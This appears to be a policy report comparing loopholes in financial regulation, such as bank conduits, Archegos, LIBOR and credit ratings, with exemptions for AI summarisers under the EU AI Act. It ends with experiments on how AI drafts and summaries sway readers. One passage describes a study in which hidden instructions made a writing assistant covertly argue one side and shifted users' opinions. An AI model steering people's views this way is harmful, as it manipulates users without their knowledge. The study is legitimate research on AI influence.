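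A liquidity guarantee looked weaker than a credit guarantee because it lapsed if the conduit's assets were in default. But the banks wrote the definition of default and tied it to slow measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The conduit's commercial paper almost always fell due before its assets met that definition, so the bank had to repay investors in nearly every case in which a credit guarantee would have required it to.

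After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden its debts in similar shells, American accounting standard-setters moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets. But the four federal bank supervisors permanently allowed banks to leave those assets out of their main capital calculation (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, 2004).

A simpler limit, based on a bank's total assets, still applied to any conduit on the balance sheet. Banks avoided that limit too by selling the conduit's "expected loss" to an outsider, while keeping the risk of rare, enormous losses. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default happens. For highly rated assets, the notes that carried it amounted to about $1 for every $1,000 of assets.

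Outstanding asset-backed commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. At the start of 2007, Citigroup sponsored $92.7 billion of it, slightly more than its regulatory capital.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the capital rules caused this. Among large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. A one-standard-deviation increase in the equity ratio was associated with a fall in this exposure equal to about 40% of its average. They found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which carried almost the same risk but saved no capital. Spain and Portugal did not lower capital requirements for conduits, and their banks sponsored none. The evidence is observational, and regulators in Spain and Portugal may have differed in other ways. But a bank that only wanted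 to invest through conduits would have had no reason to prefer the guarantee that saved capital.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, which alarmed buyers of conduit paper. By December only $833 billion of the paper was outstanding. Investors lost little because the banks honored their guarantees. Just 2.5% of the paper defaulted, and everyone with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. The banks bore the losses on the assets, which Acharya and colleagues estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. In January 2010 the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS removed the exclusion.

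The default clause appeared to limit the guarantee but almost never did. Similarly, telling caseworkers to read the whole file would appear to limit the role of tool B, the summariser, but would have no effect if they ignored the instruction.

### A family office that managed only its own money

Of the five episodes, the collapse of Archegos Capital Management most resembles a case of exemption for internal use. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 protects clients from advisers with conflicts of interest, mainly by making advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and act in their clients' interests. Archegos was a *family office*, a firm that manages the wealth of one rich family. *The Failure of Archegos Capital Management and the Modern Family Office Industry* (Murphy, 2022) identifies the lack of outside clients as the main reason such offices escaped regulation.

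Lawmakers confirmed the exemption in 2010, after the financial crisis had given them a second reason to require registration. The Congressional Research Service's *Family Office Regulation in Light of the Archegos Fallout* (2023) recounts that a Senate committee wanted large hedge funds to register partly so that regulators could spot risks to the financial system. The same committee left family offices out, reasoning that the Act was never meant to govern dealings within a family and that applying it to them would intrude on their privacy. That reasoning answers the concern about clients, but not the danger that a large investor poses to its lenders. In 2011 the SEC limited the exemption to offices that the family owns and controls and that manage only the money of the family and its key employees, as the law firm Katten explains.

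Bill Hwang ran hedge funds until 2012, when he and the funds agreed to pay $44 million to settle SEC allegations of insider trading and attempted market manipulation. The settlement effectively barred him from managing hedge funds. In 2013 he turned one of them into a family office, Archegos, and kept trading with his own fortune.

By March 2021 Bill Hwang, the founder of Archegos, reportedly had $20 billion of his own and a portfolio of $100 billion, with banks financing the other four-fifths. A 20% drop in the portfolio would wipe out his money and leave the banks with any further losses. Much of the portfolio consisted of *total return swaps*, contracts under which a bank passes on the gains and losses on a share without handing over the share. Because Archegos did not own the shares, it reportedly never filed the report required of investors who hold more than 5% of a company. Each bank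 was also unable to see what he held through the others.

The shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and the banks sold what they held. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura lost $2.87 billion, and the banks together lost around $10 billion, according to the law firm Day Pitney.

The exemption was only part of the cause. Registration would have given the SEC information on the firm's business, ownership and disciplinary history, but not necessarily a list of its positions. The swaps would have escaped the 5% rule whether or not Archegos was registered. Hwang's lenders could also have insisted on knowing his total borrowing before they lent him more.

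This gap remained open for years. A 2021 bill, H.R. 4620, would have limited the exemption to offices that manage $750 million or less and are not subject to fraud orders (Yang 2021). It did not become law, and the Congressional Research Service's August 2023 update listed only proposals. Opponents object to the cost of registration for ordinary family offices, although the bill's threshold would have spared the smaller ones.

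Lawmakers based the exemption on whose money the firm managed. Because it was the family's own, the firm seemed to be a private matter, and they did not consider who would lose if it failed. Exemptions for internal AI tools tend to follow similar reasoning, because they depend on who uses the output. In a benefits office, the users are the staff, but the claimant is the one who loses money over a bad summary.

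### What the episodes have in common

Several of these definitions failed because a firm could escape by changing one feature. Suppose a rule applies only to firms that do both X and Y, and giving up X would cost a firm $5 million while giving up Y would cost $2 million. The firm can escape by giving up whichever activity costs it least, in this case Y. Adding a third required activity, Z, cannot raise the cost of escape, and would lower it to $100,000 if giving up Z cost that much. If the rule instead applied to firms that do either X or Y, the firm would have to give up both, at a cost of up to $7 million.

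An exemption, unlike a definition, is easier to exploit when meeting any one of its conditions is enough. A provider can leave the EU AI Act's high-risk class by meeting any one of four conditions, so it will choose the easiest. The American exemption for clinical software also has four conditions, but the developer must meet them all. The EU partly compensates by denying its exemption to systems that profile people.

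Lawmakers had small or harmless users in mind when they exempted industrial banks, short interest-free credit and family offices, but they wrote the exemptions around features that a very large firm could also have. H.R. 4620's threshold and the 7% cap on the growth of nonbank banks were attempts to fix that. The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks has no such limit, so a summariser that an official uses for ten claims a month gets the same treatment as one that a national agency uses for a million. A cap on the number of people affected would be simple to write, though a vendor might try to divide one large customer into several small ones.

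Repair was slow in every case.

| Episode | What firms changed | Gap in use by | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbank banks | Gave up one of two services | 1980 | 1987 |
| Ohio payday loans | Registered under another statute | 2008 | 2018 |
| UK buy now, pay later | Kept credit interest-free and short | 2017 | 2026 |
| Conduits | Reworded a guarantee | 2001 at the latest | 2010 |
| Archegos | Turned a hedge fund into a family office | 2013 | Still open in August 2023 |

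Part of the delay came from the US and Ohio supreme courts, which both read the definition as written and told the legislature to fix it. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union read "decision" broadly. A vendor that relies on literal wording is probably safer in Colorado than in the EU.

When lawmakers close a gap, firms already using it tend to keep some of the benefit. The UK left earlier loans outside the new rules, and Congress let existing owners keep their nonbank banks. The EU AI Act likewise exempts most systems already on the market as long as their design stays the same, but it doesn't limit their sales the way the 7% cap limited the growth of those banks.

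### How far the comparison with AI holds

Avoiding the rules brought larger and more direct profits in finance than it does in AI. Cashland charged $45 where the 2008 law would have allowed about $5 in interest, and a bank could cut the capital behind a loan by 90% or more. A benefits office that buys an exempt summariser saves some paperwork and perhaps part of the price, and none of its officials gets richer. The vendor does profit, but its gain is closer to the compliance cost of tens or hundreds of thousands of euros than to the billions that conduits moved. Judged on profit alone, gaming AI rules should attract less effort.

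Avoiding a definition also takes less effort with AI. Gulf and Western had to buy a bank without commercial loans, and the conduits needed lawyers, rating agencies and guarantees, but the vendor of tool D can change a few lines of instructions. A weak incentive may be enough when avoidance takes almost no effort, so we can't tell from the financial record which effect is stronger for AI.

Gaming of AI definitions would also be harder to detect. Nonbank banks had to apply for charters, and analysts could track commercial paper weekly, so the movement of business could be measured. Nobody publishes similar figures on tools that have changed from recommending to summarising. Wrongful refusals of benefits are scattered among people who may never learn that software was involved, whereas Archegos failed within days in full view of the market. The scarcity of documented cases under the AI Act is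 therefore weak evidence that gaming is rare.

The five episodes are a biased sample, since people wrote about them because they grew large or ended badly. Definitions that firms never tried to avoid are rarely written about. Spain and Portugal help correct for this bias. Their regulators treated assets in a conduit the same as assets on the books, and the conduit business did not develop there.

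Financial regulators are still arguing about where to draw their perimeter. Since 2008, much lending and borrowing has moved from banks to investment funds and securities markets, and a shock there can spread back to banks through their loans to funds. In *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, economics professor Gustavo Pessoa argues that rules organised by type of institution miss this, and proposes adding oversight based on activities. He means borrowing heavily and promising investors quick access to money tied up in slow-selling assets. Firms got around the definition of a bank, but a firm can't stop doing these things by renaming an account, and if it does stop, the danger they create goes away too.

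Pessoa would begin by collecting data on who has lent to whom, and does not want to regulate every fund like a bank. Those data would have shown Hwang's lenders and regulators how much he owed in total. *The Perimeter of Financial Regulation* (Zanforlin, Tower and colleagues, 2009), a note written for the IMF during the crisis, warned that a wider perimeter has costs. A duty to report costs less than full supervision. The EU's register of exempt AI systems works on the same principle, but its entries leave out how many people a tool affects and how heavily staff rely on it.

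## How financial regulators dealt with inputs and effects

Gulf and Western had to give up commercial loans to escape the definition of a bank. Other influential firms stayed outside the rules without giving up anything, because they only supplied information that someone else used to make decisions. These included credit rating agencies and the banks that reported interest rates for LIBOR, once the benchmark for loans worldwide. They were in a similar position to tool B, which writes the file summary but never refuses a claim.

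Regulators eventually supervised both inputs. In other areas, they avoided listing inputs and asked what a product was in substance, or whose outcomes it affected.

### How ratings became part of the law

A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC wrote ratings into its net capital rule, which limits the risks that brokers can take. As the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* explains, bonds below "investment grade" counted for less towards a broker's capital, and the grade had to come from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* gives two examples of other rules that copied the idea. The capital a bank needed against its securities depended on their ratings, and savings institutions could not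 own bonds below investment grade. Many pension funds wrote similar limits into their investment mandates.

The SEC never defined an NRSRO. Its staff recognised agencies by letter on request, an approach the Congressional Research Service (2024) summarises as "we know it when we see it". By March 2024 there were ten recognised agencies, and three of them (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) earned 91% of the revenue.

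Regulators had thus made their own rules depend on credit ratings without supervising how the agencies produced them. Enron and WorldCom kept high ratings until a few days before they filed for bankruptcy. In 2006 Congress responded by creating a formal registration system and letting the SEC regulate the agencies' record-keeping and conflicts of interest. The conflicts mattered because bond issuers usually pay for the ratings. But according to the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies* page, the law forbids the SEC from regulating rating methods.

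There is a good argument for that ban, since a government that dictated the method would in effect be vouching for the ratings. But it also meant that the SEC could check whether an agency separated its sales staff from its analysts and could not tell the agency that its model of mortgage defaults was wrong. Top ratings on mortgage securities then proved wrong on a huge scale. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress found that inaccurate ratings had contributed significantly to the mismanagement of risk.

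The Act was meant to reduce reliance on ratings and make the agencies accountable for the ratings they issued. It required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their own rules, and bank supervisors replaced ratings of securitised loans with a formula. It also exposed the agencies to lawsuits from investors, but this change went much less smoothly.

### When the agencies refused to be experts

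Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an expert, such as an accountant, over misleading work in the registration statement for a public offering, if the expert consented in writing to being named. From 1982, an SEC rule exempted credit rating agencies recognized by the SEC (NRSROs) from this liability, but not other rating agencies (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB*, 2011). The Dodd-Frank Act ended the exemption on 22 July 2010.

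The agencies had warned that they might refuse consent, and in the week before that date they did. Their refusal stopped the public market in asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans. Investors typically bought these bonds only if they had a particular rating. SEC rules required the issuer to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, and disclosure now required the agency's consent, which the agencies were refusing. There were no public offerings on 22 July. One of the deals in difficulty was a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* (2010).

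The SEC gave way the same day. Meredith Cross, who ran the division responsible, announced in her *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) that issuers could leave ratings out of their filings for six months. The agencies were still refusing in November, when the SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in a second letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). Americans for Financial Reform (2022), an advocacy coalition, was still citing that letter more than eleven years later.

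The reform was meant to make the rating agencies more accountable, but it reduced disclosure. The official document no longer had to mention ratings, yet they kept their influence because investors could still insist on one before buying.

Martha Coakley, the Massachusetts attorney general, argued that the staff letters undermined what Congress had just enacted. She said the SEC could have waited for the market to price the new liability, recognised new agencies willing to accept it, or attempted a formal exemption with public consultation. She also doubted that the liability was as "crushing" as Moody's legal consultants claimed, because Section 11 had produced no substantial recovery in its first thirty years. An industry representative quoted in Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* said the whole public market would have closed in January without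 the extension.

Both could be right. Six months of relief was easy to defend because nobody had a replacement for the ratings and credit was still scarce. The open-ended extension is harder to defend, since it left the rating agencies with no reason to negotiate.

Lawmakers who want to make AI vendors liable for documents that people rely on could meet the same refusal. A vendor might forbid anyone to base decisions on its summaries, while benefits offices go on using them that way. Unlike the bond market, a benefits office can have its staff go back to reading the file, unless it has cut the staff who used to do it.

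### Why LIBOR lay outside the perimeter

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of estimates. Every working day a panel of banks told the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, what rate they thought they would pay to borrow from other banks. The calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Contracts worth roughly $300 trillion, from company loans to mortgages, used the resulting rates.

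Traders asked the colleagues who submitted their banks' Libor estimates to shift the figures slightly, and during the 2008 crisis some banks reported low figures to avoid looking weak. Suppose sixteen banks submit estimates and only the middle eight are averaged. If one of those eight raises its estimate by 0.02 percentage points and remains among them, the average rises by 0.0025 points. On a three-month contract covering £50 billion, that is worth about £312,500. In June 2012, British and American authorities imposed penalties of about £290 million on Barclays for misconduct involving Libor and Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro.

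UK financial regulation applied to a list of activities, such as accepting deposits, dealing in investments and giving investment advice. Submitting an estimate to the trade body that ran the benchmark was not on the list, and a bank that did so was not selling anything, advising anyone or dealing with a customer. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, could still fine Barclays because it was an authorised firm and its submissions were connected with its regulated derivatives business. The regulator had no similar power over the trade body.

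The Treasury asked Martin Wheatley, who was about to lead the new FCA, to review the system. The Wheatley Review, published in September 2012, recommended regulating both submission and administration, making benchmark manipulation a criminal offence, taking LIBOR away from the trade body, and tying submissions to real transactions. Submission and administration became regulated activities in April 2013, and banks had to put named, approved individuals in charge of submissions.

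The change left two gaps. Prosecutors pursuing earlier conduct had to rely on the general offence of conspiracy to defraud, and in July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed two former traders' convictions because the judges had misdirected the juries on when a submission was genuine. The new regime also covered only specified benchmarks, at first just LIBOR. The government added seven more in 2015, including a foreign-exchange benchmark, after a currency-trading scandal. British lawmakers had to name each benchmark, whereas the Court of Justice of the European Union's reasoning in SCHUFA, that a credit score could itself be a decision, could extend to other scores.

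Supervision could make LIBOR submitters more honest, but they still had few transactions on which to base their estimates. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, said that for one combination of currency and loan period, about a dozen banks had made only fifteen relevant transactions in the whole of 2016. The banks were uncomfortable making judgements from so little data, but the FCA persuaded them to keep submitting until the end of 2021. Most LIBOR rates stopped then, and the last ended in September 2024. The main replacements are based on actual transactions.

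A file summary is easier to supervise than LIBOR was, because an inspector can compare it with the file.

### Orange groves and economic reality

The oldest American test of substance comes from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, some smaller than an acre, and offered buyers a contract for a sister company to tend the trees and sell the fruit. On paper, each customer bought land and hired a farm manager, and neither transaction was a security that the seller had to register. Most buyers lived outside Florida and knew nothing about growing oranges. Those who took the service contract needed the company's consent to enter the land and pick the fruit.

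The Court looked at the economic reality of the arrangement. It held that an "investment contract", which the law lists as a type of security, exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits solely from the efforts of others. Some buyers had declined the service contract, but this didn't matter because the law covered offers as well as sales. Courts have since applied the test to chinchillas and casks of Scotch whisky.

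Promoters tried to get around the word "solely". In a 1973 case against Glenn W. Turner Enterprises, customers paid for self-improvement courses and earned commissions by bringing new prospects to sales meetings. Since the customers did some work, the promoter could argue that their profits did not come solely from the efforts of others. The federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected this, reasoning that anyone could evade the law by requiring a little effort from the buyer. It asked instead whether the promoter's efforts were the significant ones, on which the enterprise's success depended.

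Yew and colleagues expect AI firms to use the same human veneer, which the court dealt with half a century earlier. A judge who took the same approach to the benefits office would ask whether the caseworker's work or the summary settled the claim, and would give little weight to a signature.

A drawback of the Howey test is that nobody knows how it applies to a product until a court rules, and even then courts can disagree. Ripple, a payments company, began selling its cryptocurrency in 2013, and the SEC sued in 2020. In July 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan found that Ripple's sales to institutions were investment contracts but that its anonymous sales on exchanges were not. Less than three weeks later another judge in the same court, ruling on a different company, refused to draw that distinction. The test also depends on someone having the money and motive to litigate, which the SEC has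 but a person who has lost her sickness benefit usually does not.

### The Consumer Duty and "material influence"

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, mainly ordinary people who buy financial products. It applies to firms along a product's distribution chain to the extent that they determine or "materially influence" those outcomes, so a firm can be in scope without meeting a customer. The FCA's rulebook doesn't define material influence. Under its guidance, a firm can have it if, for example, it can influence material aspects of a product, according to *Consumer Duty* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields.

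The FCA's Consumer Duty is one of the few established rules that uses nearly the same words as the EU AI Act's exemption. *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), an FCA consultation, reports evidence that firms in some areas apply the Duty more widely and intensively than the FCA intended, rather than avoiding its scope. The problem is worst in wholesale markets, where financial firms deal with one another, and in long distribution chains. Part of this evidence probably reflects complaints from firms that want lighter rules, and it leaves out the customers whom wide compliance protected. Still, the assessment is the FCA's own, and a regulator has little reason to exaggerate firms' caution.

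The government also pressed for changes. In September 2025, after the Chancellor's Mansion House speech that summer, the FCA committed to consulting on narrowing the scope of the Consumer Duty. According to Mondaq's *FCA publishes updates on clarifying and streamlining the UK Consumer Duty*, it planned to consider more exclusions for business between firms, remove customers outside the UK from its scope, and clarify when one firm may rely on another's work. The FCA published detailed proposals on 29 June 2026. The consultation closed on 18 September, and the FCA expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027.

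The proposals would turn material influence from guidance into a rule. The Duty would not apply to a firm that can demonstrate that its role is "so limited or remote that it cannot determine or materially influence outcomes". The burden would be on the firm, as it would be on an organisation seeking to rebut the presumption in Colorado's draft rules. The FCA would also look at what a firm does and not just at its contractual rights, which would make it harder to escape the Duty by drafting a clause.

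Alongside the general test, the FCA proposes a list of exclusions. Several concern inputs to someone else's product:

- A bank that sells a standard derivative to the maker of a retail product would be outside the Duty if it supplies the derivative on general commercial terms and does not tailor it to that product.
- The manager of a fund meant only for institutions would be outside, even if another firm puts that fund into a retail product, as long as the manager has no part in it.
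- Firms that provide environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings would be outside for that activity, although investors may rely on these ratings much as they do on credit ratings.

The distinction between standard and tailored components would transfer well to AI. A general writing assistant that a caseworker happens to use resembles the standard derivative. A summariser that a vendor has configured for sickness claims, with headings that match the legal criteria, resembles the tailored one, and the vendor knows which decision it will inform.

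The FCA would also split firms that jointly make a product into two groups. "Principal" manufacturers, which have substantive control over its design or operation, would carry the full duties. "Secondary" manufacturers would only need to take reasonable care over their own contribution, including to ensure that it does not create a material risk of foreseeable harm. This is close to the sliding scale that Fox and Goldin discuss for taxes, so a small contributor would have less to gain from arguing that it is outside the rules.

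Lawyers who advise these firms doubt that the package will settle much. Travers Smith's *A lot of changes, not a lot of change* (2026) calls the limit to UK customers a significant improvement and most of the rest minor. The proposed list of covered activities ends with any other service before or after a sale. Read literally, this could bring back-office and data-recording firms into a distribution chain unless they can show that they have no material influence. Freshfields likewise concludes that the question remains a matter of judgement. The two law firms' disappointment is predictable, since their clients want certainty, but they are right that a list ending in a catch-all leaves most cases to be decided by the general test.

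Despite the Duty's broad wording, Travers Smith points out that it covers an activity only if that activity is also regulated business, something ancillary to it, a payment service or a financial promotion. A software company that sells a summariser to a lender would usually be doing none of these, even if its summaries strongly influenced lending decisions. The lender would be responsible for the tool. The FCA similarly expects a firm that outsources work to remain responsible for its customers' outcomes.

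### The SEC's attempt to cover any influential technology

In July 2023 the SEC went further and proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that would have covered almost any tool used to influence investors. The commissioners approved the proposal three to two, along party lines, according to ICI (2023), the investment funds' trade association. A firm would have had to examine each "covered technology" it used with investors, identify any conflict of interest, and eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put the firm's interests first. The SEC defined covered technology as any analytical or computational method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes".

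The SEC's examples show how broad its definition was. It covered a spreadsheet that used past correlations to recommend a mix of investments, and ordinary licensed software that a firm used to draft advertisements. It did not cover a chatbot that reset passwords, or a web page that showed an investor's balance and past returns, because the page only informed the investor.

The proposal excluded software for settling trades, routing orders or forecasting the firm's own cash needs, because these uses did not involve interacting with investors. But a firm was still using the technology in an investor interaction if an employee passed the output on to the investor. This applied when a broker used a tool to generate a recommendation and then emailed it to a client, and when an adviser drew on software's insights into a client's needs in a face-to-face meeting.

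Administrative tools were exempt only if they served clerical purposes "solely". If a chatbot both answered routine questions and discussed investments, the firm would have had to consider all of the chatbot's functions.

The SEC's wording did not cover technology "designed purely to inform investors", and a firm could have described a neutral digest of a company's accounts that way. The SEC closed part of this gap by covering software that studied a client's browsing or spending to choose which research reports to send. It treated selecting what someone reads as guiding them, a point the Commission's draft guidelines miss about neutral summaries.

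Critics strongly objected to the definition's breadth. In *Statement on the Proposals re*, Uyeda (2023), one of the two dissenting commissioners, called the definition "breathtakingly broad" and suggested that it covered a pocket calculator and perhaps an abacus. A group of trade associations said in a joint letter, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), that a definition without discernible boundaries would operate as a "de facto ban" on technology. SBAI, which sets standards for hedge funds, complained that the definition covered virtually any tool, "analogue or digital". In *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors* (2023), SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, counted nearly 100 written submissions, mostly from institutions and firms that were strongly opposed.

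The text does cover a calculator used to project a client's retirement savings, because that is forecasting an investment outcome. Uyeda's more practical complaint was that a firm had to document why a tool posed no conflict before it could treat the tool as harmless, so the paperwork grew with the number of tools rather than the number of conflicts. He thought the SEC should at most have covered dealings with investors that fell short of a recommendation, where existing rules on brokers did not apply.

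The trade associations also argued that Congress had never given the SEC this power. The SEC relied on a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act about sales practices and conflicts of interest, which the associations said supported only rules about advice to retail customers. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on private funds that rested partly on the same provision. The court held that the provision concerned retail customers, not private funds. That ruling undermined the parts of the technology proposal that protected wealthy and institutional investors, though not necessarily the rest.

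In June 2025 the SEC formally withdrew the proposal, as its notice *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) records. It dropped thirteen other proposals at the same time and gave no separate reason for this one. Control of the commission had changed after the 2024 election, so the withdrawal is stronger evidence about politics than about whether a narrower version could have worked. Because nobody ever had to comply, the industry's cost predictions remain untested.

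### Supervising tools that never leave the bank

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risks of relying on models. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition included internal tools whose output customers never saw. The agencies expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and monitor how they performed in use.

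This worked without a legal definition of a decision because supervisors already had access to the whole bank. An examiner could ask for the inventory, pick a model and ask who had tested it. Vendors' products were included, so a bank could not avoid the work by buying a model instead of building one.

Banks still had a reason to argue about the word "model". A tool on the inventory needs independent validation, which takes skilled people and time, while one that counts as a "calculator" or an "end-user tool" gets lighter checks. Monitoring for money laundering was a persistent case. Suppose software flags any customer who makes five cash deposits in a week. It only applies a rule if the bank chose five as a matter of policy, but it starts to look like a model if analysts chose five after a statistical study showed that it caught the most launderers, because the rule then rests on a theory.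 In 2021 the agencies issued a statement that let each bank decide how to classify such systems and advised sound risk management whatever the bank called them.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's briefing *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they rescinded, including the 2021 statement and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new definition requires a "complex" quantitative method. It excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. The money-laundering example is still open to argument, because the exclusion depends on how the bank arrived at the number five.

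The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It says a bank's own governance should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

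This matters for summarisers. Suppose a bank's credit committee sees a score showing a 4% chance that a borrower will default. The bank is expected to validate the model that produced the score. If the committee instead reads a language model's memo on the borrower's strengths and weaknesses, the guidance doesn't apply, though the memo may sway the committee more than the score would have. Even under SR 11-7, a bank could have argued that text is not a quantitative estimate.

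Banks have less reason to avoid the new guidance than they had with the old. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

The guidance's test of materiality is more useful for AI law. It considers both how much of the business depends on a model and what the bank uses the model for. A bank may give an immaterial model light oversight, but is still expected to identify it and watch for changes that would make it material. The AI Act's exemption has no similar expectation to watch for changes, such as an office's caseworkers coming to depend on a summariser after its provider has classified it.

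Model guidance also protects the bank rather than the people it deals with. The 2026 text defines model risk as potential adverse *financial* consequences. A model that wrongly turned away creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood would count as a problem only insofar as it cost the bank money or broke another law.

### Who carried the uncertainty

The table sets out how each approach fared. The SEC's technology proposal never applied, so its row describes what the text would have done.

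| Approach | What it caught | What it cost or missed | Who bore the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert liability for rating agencies, 2010 | In law, ratings named in public offerings | The agencies refused consent, and the SEC waived disclosure | Bond issuers, then investors |
| Regulating LIBOR submissions, 2013 | The people who made and compiled the estimates | Earlier conduct, and other benchmarks until 2015 | Few people once the law named the activity; borrowers and lenders before that |
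| Howey test, 1946 | Investment schemes under any label | Years of litigation, with inconsistent rulings | Promoters and buyers, until a court ruled |
| Consumer Duty, 2023 | Firms that shape retail products from a distance | Unneeded compliance by firms with little influence | Firms in the middle of the chain |
| SEC technology proposal, 2023 | Tools behind a human adviser | Paperwork for harmless tools | Brokers and advisers |
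| Model risk guidance, 2011 and 2026 | Internal tools that produce estimates | Validation work; generative AI since 2026 | Banks and their examiners |

A vague test makes firms more cautious only if a wrong guess is expensive. Suppose a firm thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a duty applies to it. Complying costs £50,000, and the penalty for wrongly staying out is £500,000. The expected penalty for staying out is therefore £100,000, so the firm complies even though it is probably outside the rule. If the regulator lets firms correct an honest mistake without a fine, the expected penalty is zero, and the firm waits to see whether anyone objects.

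The Consumer Duty is close to the first case, because firms deal with the FCA year after year and can face fines for past breaches. The AI Act's exemption is closer to the second, because providers avoid fines under Article 80 for honest mistakes they correct in time. The over-compliance that worries the FCA is therefore a poor guide to how providers of benefits software will behave.

The Duty and the model guidance also depended on a regulator that already supervised the firms. The vendor of tool B has no such supervisor, though an authority can ask to see its paperwork.

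## Experiments on whether AI drafts and summaries change decisions

The vendor of tool B can claim the EU AI Act's exemption because the law assumes that a file summary has little effect on the caseworker's decision. Researchers can test that assumption by giving some people an AI draft or summary and others nothing or a different version, then comparing what they write or decide. The experiments below did this with essay writers, web searchers, shoppers and doctors, but not benefits caseworkers, so their results apply to a benefits office only by analogy.

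### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Most later work on drafts builds on an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In it, 1,506 Americans were asked to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

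People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, based on labels that 500 independent judges gave the sentences. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone.

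Researchers often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The assistant's effect was about 0.5 on the writing and about 0.2 on the survey answers, so it changed people's text more than their opinions.

Laziness explains only part of why participants' posts followed the assistant's slant. Participants took 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote 63% entirely themselves. Those who finished in under 160 seconds followed it most closely, but even those who took four to six minutes wrote posts that differed noticeably from the unassisted group's. Only 30% of participants whose views the assistant contradicted, and 10% of those it agreed with, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

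Jakesch and colleagues made the assistant argue one side as strongly as they could, and chose a topic on which people's views were not entrenched. They also measured opinions only once, minutes after the writing. The effect they found is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the effect of an ordinary writing tool.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a follow-up, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, that tested more contested questions, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Across two experiments with more than 2,500 people, those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of the suggestions also moved, so an office cannot rule out influence by showing that its staff rewrote the draft.

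*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length suggestions shifted writers' opinions most. A full decision letter drafted by tool C is longer still, so it may have a larger effect.

The main evidence against lasting effects comes from a field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI covertly argued for one side of a political question for two months. The effect at the end was so small that the researchers cancelled a second survey meant to measure how long it lasted.

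That result should reduce worry about chatbots changing elections, but it is less reassuring about AI summaries of benefit claims. People have held their political views for years and hear them challenged every day. A caseworker opening a new claim has no view of the claimant, and the summary may be the first thing she reads.

### Summaries that change what readers choose

Most tests of summaries have used web searches and shopping. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had no summary. The summaries moved attitudes towards the side they stressed (*d* of about 0.25), so roughly 60% of the people who saw one leaned further that way than the average person who did not.

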